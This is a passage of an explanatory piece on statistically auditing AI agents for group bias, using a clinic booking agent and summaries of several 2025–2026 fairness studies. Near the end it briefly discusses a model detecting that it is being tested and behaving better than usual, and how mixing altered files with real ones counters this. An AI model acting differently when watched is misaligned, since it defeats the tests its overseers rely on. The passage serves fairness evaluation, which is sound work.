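Suppose the clinic also lets its agent refuse advance bookings to patients who seem unlikely to come. It wants to know whether wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of patients whose risk is actually low, rise from 10% in one group to 20% in another. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the cases needed in each group:

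(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 196 cases in each group must be independent. If the clinic writes 20 files and rewords each one ten times, it has 200 cases, but the agent will tend to treat all versions of a file alike. If half the variation in its decisions is between files, the 200 cases contain about as much information as 36 independent ones. Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the clinic would need about 3,800 in each group.

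Matched pairs can reduce this number. In a matched pair, the agent reads the same file once with label A and once with label B, so differences between patients cancel out. Suppose it wrongly refuses 8% of patients with both labels, 12% only with label B and 2% only with label A. The rates are still 10% for label A and 20% for label B, but the number of pairs needed is:

7.84 × (0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 0.10² = 102

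The clinic now needs 102 files instead of 392. It must also switch to McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the decision changed. In about 12 pairs, the agent would refuse only with label B, and in about 2, only with label A. If the label made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. If the agent's two decisions about the same file were unrelated, pairing would not help and the clinic would need 196 pairs.

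A model can also give different answers to the same request, and this variation can look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe mistaking it for bias in an early draft. They gave models job, loan and medical profiles that differed only in the person's name, which suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the usual difference between two runs on the same profile, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity.

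But the range of six random scores is usually larger than the difference between two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average range is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect. Morla and colleagues now compare the range of six names with the range of six repeated runs. They also shuffle the group labels within each set of six profiles 10,000 times to see how often chance produces group averages as far apart as the real ones.

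With these corrections, they analyzed 7,909 decisions by four models. The shuffling test found a group difference in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and type of prompt, all in hiring. In all four, candidates whose names suggested a white man scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one, the model advanced 50% of these candidates and 65% of those whose names suggested a Black woman. The models could also request more information, and how often they did so did not differ significantly by group. Each decision was a single response without working tools, so the results may not apply to an agent that looks things up and acts in several steps.

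### What average accuracy hides

An agent can make the right choice more often than another and still do more damage. In the clinic, 240 of 1,000 patients miss their appointments, including 90 of the 200 early bookers. An agent that never double-books makes the right choice for 760 patients, or 76%, while one that double-books every early booker's slot makes the right choice for 740. But never double-booking does 720 units of damage to the clinic, and double-booking the early bookers does 670.

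Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how an agent handles rare cases. If 10 of the 1,000 patients have a decisive note in their file, an agent that never reads notes can get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

The same is true of people who are unlike their group. Suppose 40 of the 200 early bookers have attendance records as good as Dana's, and 36 of them come. An agent that double-books every early booker's slot is right about only 4 of these 40 patients. If it didn't double-book their slots, it would be right about 36, but its accuracy across all patients would rise only from 74% to 77%. The clinic should therefore report a separate score for people whose own records suggest a different outcome than their group's rate does.

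A test must choose people by what the agent could have known beforehand, because even an ideal forecaster would score badly on people chosen by how their cases turned out.

A score also needs baselines. Predicting the overall rate of 24% for every patient produces a Brier score of 0.182. Predicting separate group rates for early and later bookers lowers the score to 0.171. An agent that reads each patient's whole file and also scores 0.171 does no better than one given only the booking date, however much personal detail it mentions. To find out whether the file improves the model's estimates, the operator should also run the same model once with only the group label and once with no facts about the person. In the profile experiments, extra information sometimes made a model's predictions worse.

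### An atlas of everyday decisions

The crossed design examines one kind of decision closely. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) instead searched for group differences across everyday life. They paired 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, which records how Americans spend their days, separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, for a total of 804 combinations.

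For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. It invented 20 characters for each group and chose an option as each character. The researchers kept the situation if the groups' choices differed significantly. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 could write up to three new situations. Two researchers also checked for wording that revealed the kind of group under test.

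The final atlas contains 506 cases across all 17 areas of activity in the survey. Only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, even though the model had given them different backgrounds and personalities.

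Because the researchers searched for differences, the atlas can't show how common they are. With up to four attempts at each of the 804 combinations, tested at the 5% level, chance alone could have produced as many as 150 cases. But most of the cases probably aren't due to chance. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max chose for the same characters in 306 of the situations, the groups' choices fell in the same order in 93% and 94% of cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the characters' descriptions, so this agreement may partly reflect stereotypes in them.

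The atlas shows how models portray members of a group, which is a different task from deciding about a real person. The model generated the characters' personal details, so they aren't independent evidence about anyone. The closest practical risk is a personal assistant that guesses what its user wants. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, an agent assumes that a Native American user prefers informal channels, so it texts a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user then has less evidence if they later complain.

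The researchers also asked 500 American adults which case in each pair deserved review more. Across 8,010 choices, they gave priority to cases with high stakes and cases where a whole group chose alike. The area of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, so auditors who look only at areas such as hiring and health would miss many cases that worry people.

### Objections to these tests

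Invented cases may not predict what an agent does at work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Asking three commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

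So passing a simple test isn't strong evidence that the agent will behave well in deployment. The clinic can get better evidence by altering copies of real files and giving them to the agent with its usual instructions and tools, but with a copy of the calendar so that the test doesn't affect patients. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

People may also disagree about the right answer. When participants in the atlas study judged the same pair of cases, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an alarm when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it was realistic. A crowd asked to judge whether behavior looks realistic can therefore approve a familiar stereotype.

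The clinic's tests avoid much of this disagreement because its records and stated losses determine the right action. Those records and losses don't determine whether the agent may consider a patient's age, so the clinic should decide that openly and report the results of tests involving age separately. Some tests can find mistakes without an agreed answer. If an agent changes its decision because a patient is left-handed, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. Similarly, if a model's group rates are inconsistent with its overall rate, at least one of those rates is wrong.

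A model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Morla and colleagues made each decision in a separate request, so the model could not compare profiles that differed only in the name. A model could still detect that a profile looks artificial, but the clinic can reduce this risk by mixing its altered files with ordinary ones. It can then compare the agent's decisions about the altered files with those about similar real patients.

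Finally, an agent could pass many fairness tests by ignoring groups altogether. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group alike. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. One asks whether a US synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which the law allows. One score measures how often a model draws a distinction when it should, and another measures whether it avoids drawing one when it shouldn't.

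Models do poorly on such questions, but they may know more than their answers show. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Ten models did significantly better on four sets of tests when prompted to identify the relevant group differences before deciding.

The crossed design also detects an agent that ignores groups. When the file contains no personal fact, such an agent treats a 45% risk and a 19% risk the same way, so it must make the wrong choice for either the early booker or the later one.
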